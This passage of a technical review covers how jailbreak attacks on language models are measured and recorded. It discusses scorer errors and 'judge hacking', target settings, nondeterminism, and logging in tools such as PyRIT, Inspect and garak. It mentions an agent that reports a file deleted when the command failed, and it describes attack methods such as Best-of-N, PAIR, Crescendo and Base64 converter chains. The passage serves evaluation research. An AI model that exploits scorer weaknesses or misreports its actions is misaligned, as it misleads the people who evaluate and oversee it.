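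The paper counts 1,437 of the labeled responses (22%) as harmful. It swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but it also reports that the most harmless ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.

Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so StrongREJECT had many chances to mark a harmless response as a success. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for precision. Schwinn and colleagues call this implicit judge hacking, because the attack benefits from the scorer's errors without being designed to. A version of GCG that uses the scorer's verdict to optimize its suffix selects for those errors more directly.

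The error formula can also take in the effect of repeated attempts, which turn a 1% FPR per response into 39.5% over 50 independent failed responses. Suppose an attack really achieves 20% of goals and the scorer recognizes all of them. The reported rate would be

$$0.20 + 0.395\times 0.80 = 51.6\%.$$

Correcting the measured success rate with the 1% false positive rate would leave about 51%, while correcting it with the 39.5% rate recovers the true 20%. Even JADES's 5.8% false positive rate would grow to 45% over ten independent responses. The growth could be slower if a scorer repeats the same mistake on similar responses, as it may. Testers should therefore measure errors on the verdict for each goal, after the attack has selected its responses.

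Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several passing responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of five would be harmful 71% of the time. They also offer a set of 41 requests on which scorers performed better, averaging 70% accuracy. Using only those requests would improve the measurement but leave out harms that are harder to judge.

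### Scorer temperature and repeated scoring

A scorer based on a language model may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this with four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns), five target models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama Guard 3 as scorers. They ran each attack with five random seeds.

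Their success rate requires several harmful verdicts in a row:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_{nj},$$

where $r_{nj}$ is 1 if the $j$-th verdict on prompt $n$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. One harmless verdict is enough to fail the prompt. They apply the same rule during the search, where the attack keeps a prompt only after it has received the required number of harmful verdicts. This number is the generation threshold.

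| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Final scoring requires 10 harmful verdicts instead of 1 | Falls by 12 to 24 points in all 11 setups |
| Scorer temperature in final scoring rises from 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
| Generation threshold rises from 1 to 10 | Final rate with 10 verdicts rises by 12 to 30 points |
| Scorer temperature during the search varies from 0 to 1 | Differs by at most 8 points in most setups, but up to 30 for Best-of-N with the larger scorer |

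Requiring ten verdicts lowered PAIR's success rate from 96% to 80%, but the order of PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N stayed the same. At a scorer temperature of 0, one verdict and ten gave the same success rate. The target's temperature changed the rate by at most 18 points, with no consistent direction. Random seeds usually changed it by at most 20 points, but by up to 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger scorer.

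The paper contradicts itself about the largest effect. Its introduction says that a higher scorer temperature inflates the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points, but its results describe a fall of 54 points, from 86% to 32%, for Crescendo with ten required verdicts. The second account makes more sense, because a response that the scorer flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being flagged ten times in a row.

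The number of prompts is also unclear. The results section refers to a set of 10, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. The appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 runs. The prompts come from a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, so the smaller number seems more likely. The 95% interval around 86% would be about 74% to 93% with 50 runs (10 prompts and five seeds), compared with 85% to 87% with 5,000.

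Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates success, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they had no human labels. Requiring ten harmful verdicts removes some false positives, but it can also reject a response that is harmful and that the scorer labels harmful 90% of the time. A majority vote would reduce random variation and be less likely to reject such a response. Neither rule corrects a mistake that the scorer makes every time, and neither does setting the temperature to 0, which only makes the scorer's mistakes repeatable.

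Even at temperature 0, a hosted scorer may not give the same verdict each time. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Testers who use a hosted model as a scorer should save each verdict, even if they expect it to stay the same.

### Separating the search from the final result

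A scorer can affect the result before final scoring begins, through the generation threshold. A higher threshold makes the attack keep searching for a response that the scorer flags consistently. That response may be clearly harmful, or the scorer may be making the same mistake each time. In Best-of-N, a higher threshold can also increase the number of attempts, since the search continues until a prompt meets the threshold or the budget runs out. The 12-to-30-point increase may therefore partly reflect extra attempts.

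If the same scorer guides the search and judges the final result, as Qwen3-30B did for PAIR, any mistake that ended the search will probably recur in the final judgment. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using an independent final scorer where possible and disclosing any shared role. A second scorer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and Schwinn and colleagues found that many do.

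An attack's name doesn't always reveal what guided it. Schwinn and colleagues describe PAIR in one place as using feedback from a safety scorer, and in another as working independently of such feedback. A record with separate entries avoids this confusion. The entries below are for an invented PAIR run:

| Field | Scorer that guides the search | Scorer that reports the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer and version | Llama Guard 3 8B, exact revision | StrongREJECT rubric on a named model, exact revision |
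| Text it receives | Goal and current response | Goal and saved response |
| Instructions and settings | Default instructions, temperature 0 | Full rubric text, temperature 0 |
| Rule for a verdict | "Unsafe" label | Rescaled score above 0.5 |
| Repeated scoring | One verdict | Three verdicts, majority decides |
| Effect of the verdict | Goes back to the attacker model; a success stops all streams | Changes only the reported rate |
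| Responses scored | Each response as it arrives | Every saved response, including those the search rejected |
| Saved output | Raw verdict, attempt number and stream | All ratings, reasoning and raw text |
| Unreadable output | Retry once, then continue the search | Retry once, then send to a person |
| Check against people | None | 200 random responses, with TPR and FPR by target |

Testers need to draw the sample for human review from both the responses the scorer counted as successful attacks and those it counted as failures. With labels for the counted successes alone, as in Schwinn and colleagues' dataset, they can calculate the scorer's precision but not how many real successes it missed. If the success rate counts a goal as achieved when any response to it succeeds, people should also check the final verdicts on a sample of goals by reading every response to each one.

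## What must be recorded about the target, and can a run be repeated exactly?

Anyone with the saved responses can score them again, but repeating an attack requires the same target, and a name such as "Llama 3.1 8B" identifies only part of it. Chouldechova and colleagues write the target's response as

$$R = L(P;\phi),$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $L$ is the system under attack and $\phi$ is its configuration, including the system prompt, the temperature and the maximum response length. Some attacks change $\phi$ and leave the prompt alone, as Generation Exploitation does with the sampling settings. The record therefore has to show which settings the tester fixed and which the attack varied.

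Nguyen and colleagues also ask for the tokenizer version, the numerical precision, the request format and whether the model writes separate reasoning. A full entry would cover these parts:

| Part of the target | What to save |
|---|---|
| Weights | File fingerprint for a local model; dated version name and test dates for a hosted one |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Version and any added special tokens |
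| Chat template | Full text, and the prompt after formatting |
| System instructions | Full text, or a note that there were none |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties, random seed, stop sequences |
| Length limits | Maximum response length, context length, and how the software handled longer text |
| Numerical precision | Number format of the weights and of the model's working memory |
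| Serving software and hardware | Exact version, GPU type, batch settings |
| Reasoning mode | On, off or effort level, with any reasoning text returned |
| Tools | Names, versions, descriptions given to the model, permissions |
| Outer filters | Version and thresholds if known; otherwise every block or error message |

### System instructions, chat templates and reasoning

Changing the system prompt can affect the success rate as much as changing the attack. *RAID* (2025) tested several attacks on Llama 2 7B. COLD-Attack succeeded on 50% of requests with a basic system prompt and 20% with a more complex one, while GCG succeeded on 20% with the basic prompt. A reader who took COLD-Attack's lower figure from one paper and GCG's from another would think the two attacks were equally effective, although COLD-Attack's success rate was 30 percentage points higher when both were tested with the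 basic prompt.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) treats one small model, Gemma 3 4B, as 100 different targets. Each target has its own system prompt, such as a persona, a set of safety rules or a required output format, and receives the same 2,622 attack prompts. This design makes sense for a model that many companies will deploy with their own instructions.

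The chat template can also contain instructions that the user never sees. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) is mainly about attackers who exploit this, but it also tests a protective use. Adding safety instructions to both the system prompt and the template raised the refusal rate for malicious prompts by an average of 12.5%, and the models still answered every prompt in a harmless test set. Two testers who use identical weights but different template files may therefore be attacking different targets.

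A defense may also work only with the template its developers intended. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), the attack success rate against Llama 2 with the SSRD defense was 3.1% when the attack and the defense both used the model's own template, and 46.3% when the defense used a "raw" template instead.

Removing the template altogether is a poor way to measure its effect. *ASCII Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 25.6% with the template and 13.4% without it, from 320 responses each. But 76.9% of the responses without the template were degenerate text, compared with 0.3% with it, and most of the apparent successes without the template were degenerate too. The paper concludes that these figures give no estimate of the template's effect on attack success. Scoring the same sample by matching refusal phrases made the problem worse, showing a 52.5-point effect, because garbled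 text contains no refusal.

Reasoning mode can matter even when ordinary requests show little sign of it. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives the share of safe responses for two models with and without it:

| Model | No attack, reasoning off | No attack, reasoning on | Jailbreaks, reasoning off | Jailbreaks, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
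| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 97.3% | 75.6% | 52.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 75.0% | 84.3% | 42.1% |

When every unsafe response was counted as a success, reasoning raised the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 24.4% to 48.0%. Testers should also record whether the scorer was given the reasoning text, since a model may discuss a harmful request there and then refuse it in the answer.

### Output length

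HarmBench found that success rates vary with the number of tokens the target may generate. One explanation is that a short limit cuts a response off before it reaches the harmful part. For example, a response may open with an introduction and a list of materials, and give the instructions only several hundred tokens later.

Another explanation is that the scorer's errors vary with response length. Suppose 30% of responses are harmful under both a short and a long length limit, and the scorer correctly labels 95% of them as harmful. If it also wrongly labels as harmful 5% of the harmless responses under the short limit and 20% under the long one, the reported success rate rises from 32% to 42.5%, even though the target produces harmful responses at the same rate.

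Testers can separate the two explanations by shortening saved long responses to several lengths and asking people to label each version. If the human labels change with length, the limit affects how much harmful material the target delivers. If only the scorer's verdicts change, the difference comes from the scorer. Both effects may occur at once.

Researchers can also use the same saved responses to compute the success rate at any shorter limit without calling the target again, because a limit normally cuts off the text without changing the tokens before it. They need a record of why each response ended to tell a finished answer from one that reached the limit. This method doesn't work for PAIR and other adaptive attacks.

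### Defaults that enter a result unnoticed

If a paper says only "we ran the model in Ollama", the temperature was probably 0.8, the default in Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*. Google Cloud has listed a default of 1.0 for its hosted models. An unreported temperature can therefore differ between services, and the difference matters most when an attack gets many attempts and a single success counts.

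The target's temperature is worth recording, although Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that testers need not report it when they evaluate finished attacks. They found that its effect had no consistent direction, but the effect was as large as 18 points, which is more than the gap between many published attacks. Recording the temperature takes only one field.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is harder to work out later if it wasn't recorded. Ollama's documentation gives three different defaults. The Modelfile page lists 2,048 tokens, and the FAQ lists 4,096. In *Context length*, the default depends on the memory of the graphics processor (GPU): about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 up to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. Two people could therefore type the same command on different computers and get different limits.

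This could affect attacks with long prompts. One attack in Nguyen and colleagues' study puts 20 question-and-answer pairs before the request. The context length of 2,048 tokens leaves about 100 tokens for each pair, so longer examples would not all have fit. Logging the prompt's length and any text the software dropped would show whether the target received the whole attack.

Ollama's documentation gives the random seed a default of 0 and says that setting it to a specific number makes the model generate the same text for the same prompt. This implies that an unchanged request always gets the same answer by default, yet Nguyen and colleagues got varied answers with a listed seed of 0.

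The sampling code in one release of Ollama suggests an explanation. It leaves the random-number generator unfixed if the seed is −1 and fixes it for any other value, including 0. If the user doesn't send a seed, that release uses −1, despite what the documentation says. Sending 0 should therefore repeat the same random choices, but omitting the seed should not. Most likely, the 0 in the study came from the documentation and never reached the software, although the version the team used may have handled seeds differently.

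The safest record is the request as the software sent it and the settings that the server reports after loading the model. Ollama's programming interface can return a fingerprint of the model files, the level of quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), the chat template, the context length and the fully formatted prompt. The record should also include the software version, since Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows and installs them on restart.

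The target's numerical precision needs its own entry in the record. Ollama can store the model's working memory of a conversation with 16, 8 or 4 bits per number, and warns that the 4-bit setting may noticeably reduce precision in long contexts. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) warns that approximating a model's internal values can make it less safe, so a tester who compresses a model to fit a smaller GPU may be attacking a less safe version of it.

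### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the random seed no longer matters. The output can still change if the scores change slightly between runs.

A model's outputs can change between identical runs because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Language models add up long lists of numbers at every step, and although they keep more digits, rounding can still change the totals. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks first, and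 everything after that token may then be different.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines argued that the same prompt can produce different responses mainly because the server's load changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that GPUs finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argued that this is not the main cause, since the calculations that produce a response usually avoid operations whose order varies in this way.

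LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains why the same prompt and settings can produce different results. Kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums into blocks, and the split depends on the batch size. A different split adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Other users' requests can change the batch size and so affect the result.

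Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with the standard kernels and one with the new kernels, according to a summary by zhu-weijie (2025), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company released the code, and LMSYS built on it to add deterministic output to SGLang, a program for serving models.

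This is strong evidence that exact repetition is technically possible, even on a busy server. But the tester or the provider has to turn it on, and it doesn't make different programs produce the same text. A user on the forum of vLLM, another serving program, ran the same model without random sampling in vLLM and in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and got similar but not identical text. According to the reply in *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, this is expected and results from differences in kernels, batching and numerical precision.

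Sampling at a higher temperature adds another step where rounding can matter. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a random number to pick a token. A fixed seed makes the random numbers repeat, but rounding can still change the probabilities. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.6000, "Sorry" has the rest, and the software picks "Sure" for any draw below the probability of "Sure". With a fixed seed, the draw might be 0.5999 every time, so the software picks "Sure". If rounding lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.5998, the software picks "Sorry" for the same draw.

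The effect can vary a great deal between hosted models. Monteuuis and colleagues tested two Claude models and found exact-match rates of 98.5% and 58.5%. The prompts covered facts, arithmetic, code, creative writing and reasoning, and responses to some prompts varied more than responses to others. The team used harmless prompts because jailbreaks would have broken the provider's terms of service.

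The test measures changes in wording, so it can't be used to predict how often a jailbreak verdict would change. Two responses can differ by a word and both still be refusals. But in an adaptive attack, small differences may grow as the search continues.

### Hosted models that change or disappear

Providers offer random seeds, but a seed does not guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly. OpenAI describes the result as "mostly deterministic", and Google Cloud offers a "best effort" to repeat a response. Cohere says that the same seed gives the same tokens in consecutive requests, but warns that later updates to the underlying model may invalidate the seed.

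A dated version name, such as Cohere's command-a-plus-05-2026, is more informative than a general name that a provider can point at a new model. But it may not cover the serving software or the filters around the model. Monteuuis and colleagues note that commercial systems typically add rules, classifiers and moderation layers whose design the provider doesn't disclose. If a provider tightens one of these, an attack's success rate can fall even though the model and its name stay the same.

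An outside tester often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. The reply to a blocked request may look different from a refusal written by the model, so saving the full reply, including error codes and the stated reason for stopping, helps more than recording only "failed".

To check for unannounced changes to the target, testers can send a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of a study and again before any later comparison. They should compare success rates instead of exact wording, since the wording may vary even if the target hasn't changed. The set also has to be fairly large. If the true success rate on 100 goals is 30% both times, two runs can differ by up to about 13 points by chance at the 95% level, so a fall from 30% to 20% would be weak evidence of an update. The provider could also notice the repeated prompts and block them, which would affect the result.

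Once a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer run attacks on it. They can try the same attack on its successor, but the result won't show how the retired model would have responded.

### Agents and their surroundings

For an agent that can browse, run code or send email, the target also includes whatever the agent can reach. A search tool may return different pages tomorrow. A new version of a tool may rename a command or ask for confirmation before deleting a file, and that change alone could lower the attack's success rate.

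The record should include the tools' versions, the tool descriptions that the model received, the model's permissions, the initial state of files, databases, accounts and web pages, and the date and time that the agent saw. A snapshot of a virtual machine or container can preserve much of this in one file, but it can't preserve a live website or an outside service.

Repeated attempts need a rule for resetting the environment. Suppose an attack tries to make an agent forward a confidential file, and the agent moves the file to another folder during the first attempt. Without a reset, the second attempt may fail because the file is missing, and the log could make it look as if the agent resisted. Leftover changes, such as a permission granted during an earlier attempt, can also help an attack.

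Saved tool outputs allow only a partial replay. A tester can return the recorded search results as long as the agent makes the same searches in the same order. If a changed word leads the agent to search for something else, there is no saved result to return, and the tester must either stop the replay or use the live tool. Live results may have changed since the original run, so even an exactly repeatable model can produce a new result.

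Testers should save the final state of the environment along with the transcript. An agent may write that it has deleted a file when the command failed, and a scorer that reads only the transcript would wrongly count this as a success.

### What can be repeated exactly

Exact repetition is realistic for calculations on saved data, such as recomputing a success rate from stored verdicts, and for converters with fixed rules. It is also realistic for a local model if the tester keeps the weights, formatted prompts, software, hardware and random seeds the same, and uses kernels whose results don't depend on how inputs are batched. An adaptive attack needs the same control over the attacker model and the search scorer. An agent also needs a restorable environment with no live services.

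Most other runs can be repeated only statistically, by checking whether several complete runs give similar success rates. This applies to runs on open-weight models with different hardware or serving software, and on hosted models that are still available and have not changed in ways that matter. For this comparison, the original team has to report how much its own runs varied. A second run can produce different text without contradicting the first, and it may reach a similar success rate by succeeding on different goals.

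Results from retired models, hosted models that have since changed, and agents on the live web may survive only as transcripts. Other researchers can rescore these, but the transcripts can't show how the target would have responded to another attempt.

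## How do red-teaming tools record a configuration?

Few testers would write down every setting by hand, so the record of an attack depends largely on what the software saves. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, keeps one of the more detailed records. It saves the prompts, the responses and a description of each component. It also computes a fingerprint of each description, so that testers can quickly check whether the descriptions from two runs match.

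*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework of the same name, which has changed a lot since. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026. According to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, that version renamed several core concepts and moved conversations into a new memory model. On 4 December 2026, the current release was 1.2.1, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on the Python Package Index. The rules below come from code and documentation that Microsoft published in May and June 2026, shortly before 1.0.0, so anyone using a newer release should check them against its source code.

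### Component identifiers

PyRIT describes each target, scorer, converter and attack with a component identifier. The identifier gives the component's class (the code that defines it), where that class is located in the software, the settings that affect the component's behavior, and any components nested inside it, which PyRIT calls children. For example, a scorer that uses a language model has that model as a child.

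Microsoft's code computes the fingerprint in a few steps. It drops settings that have no value and replaces each child with the child's own fingerprint. It then writes what is left as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with the field names in alphabetical order and no spaces. For an invented converter that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, the text might be:

`{"class_module":"converters.shift","class_name":"ShiftConverter","offset":3}`

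Finally, PyRIT runs this text through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 64 characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice two different texts never share one. Changing the 3 to a 4 gives a hash that looks unrelated to the first.

Without the alphabetical order, two records could list the same settings in different orders and get different hashes. PyRIT does not reorder lists, though, so a chain that applies Base64 and then ROT13 gets a different hash from one that applies ROT13 first.

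### Changing one setting in a small attack

Suppose an attack shifts the letters of a request, encodes the result in Base64 and sends it to a target, and a scorer based on a second model grades the response. PyRIT would describe it as a tree. In this simplified version, the letter in brackets stands for each component's hash:

```
Whole attack (W)
├── Technique (K)
│   └── Attack (A)
│       ├── Target (T), temperature 0.7
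│       ├── Scorer (S)
│       │   └── Scoring model (M)
│       └── Converters, in order
│           ├── Letter shift (C), offset 3
│           └── Base64 (B)
└── Goal (G)
```

PyRIT computes the hashes from the bottom up. If $H$ means "write as sorted JSON and apply SHA-256", the hashes that depend on the letter shift are

$$\begin{aligned}
C &= H(\text{letter shift},\ \text{offset}=3)\\
A &= H(\text{attack class},\ T,\ S,\ [C, B])\\
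K &= H(\text{technique class},\ A)\\
W &= H(\text{whole-attack class},\ K,\ G).
\end{aligned}$$

If a tester changes the offset to 4, $C$ changes. $A$ is a hash of text that contains $C$, so $A$ changes too, followed by $K$ and $W$. The other five hashes stay the same.

This makes it easy to find a difference between two long records. Starting at the top, a reader would see that $W$ differs but $G$ matches, so the goal is the same and the technique differs. The reader could then follow the mismatched hashes down to the letter shift, whose stored setting is 3 in one record and 4 in the other. A single hash of the whole configuration would only show that something had changed.

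### Why PyRIT stores each prompt twice

PyRIT keeps the text of every message from before and after the converters run. Microsoft's list of database columns includes a hash for each version, which makes it easy to search for a prompt that appears in several runs.

In the example above, the original is a readable request and the converted version is a Base64 string. The converted version shows what the target received. Testers need the original to send the same request through a different converter or to check that a response addresses it. Storing both matters most for model-based paraphrasers, whose output testers can't reliably regenerate.

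PyRIT also supports converters for responses. If a converter translates an answer back into English, the record can hold the answer in both languages.

The two fields record only the text before the first converter and after the last. If the converters are a letter shift and Base64, a reader can work out the text in between. But if one model translates the prompt, another paraphrases the translation, and the final prompt has lost its harmful part, a reader can't tell which step removed it. Testers who use several model-based converters should save the output of each one.

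### Conversations and scores

PyRIT stores the target once for each conversation and raises an error if a program tries to assign a different target to the same conversation. The result of an attack links to every conversation involved. For a tree search such as TAP, these include the branches the attack abandoned and the attacker model's own conversation.

Exporting with the wrong function can lose part of this record. Microsoft's *pyrit models* documentation describes one function that returns everything and a second that returns the main conversation and the abandoned branches but leaves out the attacker model's conversation as an internal detail. A tester who uses the second would have the prompts that the target received but not the attacker model's instructions or its earlier drafts.

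Exporting results matters because PyRIT keeps them in a database and doesn't write a report file, according to DefectDojo's *PyRIT* page. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking security problems, imports one finding per attack result, with the outcome, the number of turns, the scorer's verdict on the final response and the conversation's ID, which is useful only while the original database exists.

PyRIT stores scores in their own database table. Each entry includes the score's value, the scorer's identifier, any explanation and a link to the graded message. Several scorers can therefore grade the same response without overwriting each other's scores, so the format suits rescoring well.

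PyRIT's records can have gaps. According to Microsoft's *pyrit memory* documentation, a component can mark a message as temporary, and PyRIT then doesn't save it and gives no warning. PyRIT may still save the message's score, with no link to the text. That score still counts in a total, but nobody can check it or grade the response again. PyRIT also discards any extra information about an attack result that it can't write as JSON.

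### The evaluation hash

The full hash changes if a tester moves the same model to another server, because the target's settings include the server's address. PyRIT therefore also computes an evaluation hash, which leaves out details that shouldn't distinguish equivalent runs.

A scorer's evaluation hash includes the scorer's own settings and the class, model name, temperature and top-p of the language model it uses. Two teams that run the same scorer on different servers get the same hash, so they can look up the same accuracy figures.

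Microsoft's rule for attacks removes much more. In version 0.14.0, it leaves out the scorer and all seed prompts from the dataset, including the goal. It keeps only the target's class and temperature. It also keeps the attacker model's class, name, temperature and top-p. Converters and reusable prompts, such as jailbreak templates, are kept in full.

The table shows how several changes to the example would affect the two hashes of the whole attack:

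| Change between two runs | Full hash | Evaluation hash |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shift of 4 instead of 3 | Changes | Changes |
| The two converters swap places | Changes | Changes |
| Target temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7 | Changes | Changes |
| Different top-p for the target | Changes | Same |
| Different target model, same class and temperature | Changes | Same |
| Different scorer | Changes | Same |
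| Different goal | Changes | Same |
| New PyRIT version, same classes, locations and declared settings | Same | Same |

Different models often share a class because many companies offer the same type of programming interface. Attacks on a heavily safety-trained model and a model with no safety training can therefore have the same evaluation hash.

This makes sense if the tester wants to know how a technique performs across many targets and goals. However, two experiments with the same evaluation hash used the same technique but aren't necessarily comparable. PyRIT's rule ignores the scorer, so the low-resource-language attack's results of 96.0% and 2.7%, which came from different scorers, would have the same evaluation hash. Averaging all results with that hash would give about 49%, which is far from both.

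PyRIT also computes separate evaluation hashes for the target and the scorer. Requiring all three hashes and the list of goals to match would be a much better filter. It would still miss some differences, partly because the target's evaluation hash includes only the target's class, model name, temperature and top-p.

The recorded model name can also fail to identify the model. On some cloud services, customers choose their own name for each deployment of a model. PyRIT has a separate field for the underlying model's name, but if the tester leaves it empty, the evaluation hash uses the deployment's name instead. Two deployments of the same model then look different, and a deployment that switches to a new model looks unchanged.

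The rule for computing the evaluation hash has changed between versions. In March 2026, Microsoft's *pyrit identifiers* documentation described a rule that kept seed prompts marked as general techniques. By May, Microsoft had excluded that list of seed prompts and put reusable technique prompts in a different part of the tree. An unchanged attack could therefore get a new evaluation hash after an update. Anyone who saves an evaluation hash should also save the PyRIT version and the full tree, so that others can recompute the hash under a single rule.

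### What the hashes miss

PyRIT stores its version number with each identifier but doesn't include it in either hash. If a developer fixes a bug in the Base64 converter without changing its name, location or settings, the old and new converters will have the same hash even if they produce different prompts. Fixes like this can change a success rate considerably, as AdversariaLLM reports for GCG.

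The stored version number helps a reader notice an update, but not a tester's own edits to the code, because those leave the number unchanged. For a modified copy, the record needs the exact revision of the code, or the code itself.

The hash includes the location of each class, so moving a class to another file changes the hash even if the converter still produces the same text. A mismatch is therefore a reason to compare the stored settings, but it doesn't prove that the attack behaved differently.

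In the May 2026 code, when PyRIT loads a stored identifier that has no version number, it fills in the version of PyRIT installed on the computer in use. A record from an early release could then appear to come from a much later one.

#### Settings that nobody declared

The hash covers only the settings that a component's developer chose to declare. Microsoft asks developers to include anything that changes the component's output and to leave out rate limits, retry counts and logging options. Leaving out retry counts is reasonable for dropped connections, but the hash then also misses extra attempts at blocked requests. PyRIT can save a list of retries with each attack result, including the error that caused each one, so a reader may still find the extra attempts in the trace.

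The limit on the number of turns may also be missing from PyRIT's record of an attack's configuration. The standard fields for an attack cover the attacker model's prompts and the nested components, so the turn limit affects the hash only if the attack's developer declares it as an additional setting. PyRIT stores the number of turns that each attack used, but the limit can't be determined from that number.

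Settings with no value cause a similar problem. PyRIT leaves them out of the hash so that developers can add an optional setting to a component without changing the hashes of existing configurations. But if a tester doesn't set a temperature, the provider's default applies, and the hash stays the same even if the provider changes that default. Testers can avoid this by setting the temperature even when they want the default.

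PyRIT stores system instructions as a message in the conversation, which makes them easy to overlook. Two runs can have the same target hash but very different system instructions, so a comparison needs to include these messages as well as the target hashes.

PyRIT also builds each identifier once, when a program first requests it, and then reuses it. If someone runs an attack, changes a setting on the same converter object and runs the attack again, the second run may have the first run's identifier. Creating a new converter for each configuration avoids this.

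#### Shortened values and lost settings

Older versions of PyRIT could shorten long text settings before saving them. This might affect an attacker model's instructions, which can run to several pages. PyRIT computed the hash from the full text, stored it with the shortened version, and kept that hash when it reloaded the record.

By June 2026, PyRIT stored these values in full and recomputed the hash whenever it loaded a record, ignoring the stored one. This is safer for new records because the hash always matches the stored settings. But a newer version loading an old record with shortened text would hash the shortened text and get a different result, unless Microsoft's migration tools correct for this.

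Opening an old database in a newer version of PyRIT can also change it, because PyRIT updates the database's structure by default when it starts, according to Microsoft's *memory models* guide. Testers can preserve a published result by copying the database first.

If a paper publishes only hashes of its settings, readers can check a copy they already have, but they can recover a missing setting only by guessing it. If only a target's temperature is missing, a reader could try the 21 values from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 and see whether any of them gives the stored hash. Several pages of missing instructions can't be guessed this way because there are far too many possible texts. If the reader finds a likely copy, perhaps in an old release of the software, the hash can show whether it is the right one.

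### Inspect

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes one log file for each run. The file includes the task and its arguments, the dataset, the model and its settings, and the version of Inspect. If the code is in a Git repository, the log also identifies the commit, which is a saved revision of the code. This fills one of the gaps in PyRIT's hashes, although the log still wouldn't include any edits that the tester hadn't committed.

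Inspect's log contains the full history of each test item, including the messages, the model's output, the scores and a sequence of events such as model calls and tool calls. The tool can apply a new scorer to a saved log, so rescoring doesn't require custom software.

Inspect is a general evaluation tool, so it has no standard field for a converter chain. An attack usually runs inside a solver, Inspect's term for the code that produces a response to each item. Inspect logs the attack's settings if the tester passes them to the solver as arguments. If the tester writes them directly into the code, a reader has to find them in the right commit.

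Inspect also records how many times it ran each item and how it combined the scores. By default it takes the average, but a reader can calculate an any-success rate from the individual scores in the same log.

### garak

The scanner garak writes a report with one JSON object per line. The report begins with the run's configuration and the garak version, then lists each attempt and the summary counts for each combination of attack and scorer. A second file lists only the successful attacks, so that file alone isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

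An example in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* shows that a complete configuration file can still leave questions unanswered. The file selects two groups of attacks (called "probes" in garak) and sets the number of responses per prompt to seven and the success threshold to 0.5. It also has fields for scorers ("detectors" in garak) and converters ("buffs").

The scorer setting in this example is "auto", which lets garak choose a scorer for each attack. That choice can change between garak versions, so a reader needs either the scorer names from the report's results or the exact version. The random seed is null, which means the tester didn't fix one. The target's name and type are also null, so a reader with only this file can't tell which model garak tested.

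The summary counts in garak's reports are based on responses, so a reader can calculate an any-success rate from the individual attempts but not from these counts.

### JailbreakBench's archive

JailbreakBench publishes a collection of attack prompts, which it calls artifacts, so that researchers can test new defenses against existing attacks. Each file covers one attack on one target. For each goal, the file records the final prompt, the target's response, the verdict and the number of queries used.

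This is enough to rescore the final responses or send the saved prompts to another model, but not to reconstruct an adaptive search. If PAIR drew nine responses for a goal, the archive would contain one of them and a count.

Researchers who submit an attack decide which of its settings to include, so one team may list the attacker model's temperature while another leaves it out. Even careful entries may use different field names, so software can't reliably compare them.

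### Shared formats

Every Eval Ever is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, an evaluation research group. It offers a common format for results from different harnesses and a public database to collect them. The format has standard fields for the source of a result, the model, the metric and the generation settings. Researchers can also attach results for individual test items.

It was designed for evaluations in general and has no dedicated fields for an attacker model or a converter chain. Researchers can record these in free-form fields for additional details, but different teams may use different names for the same thing. A program that searches for "converters" would miss a record that calls them "transformations". A small agreed set of attack fields would solve most of this problem. PyRIT's tree would be a good starting point because it already keeps the attacker model, the target,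 the scorer and the ordered converters separate.

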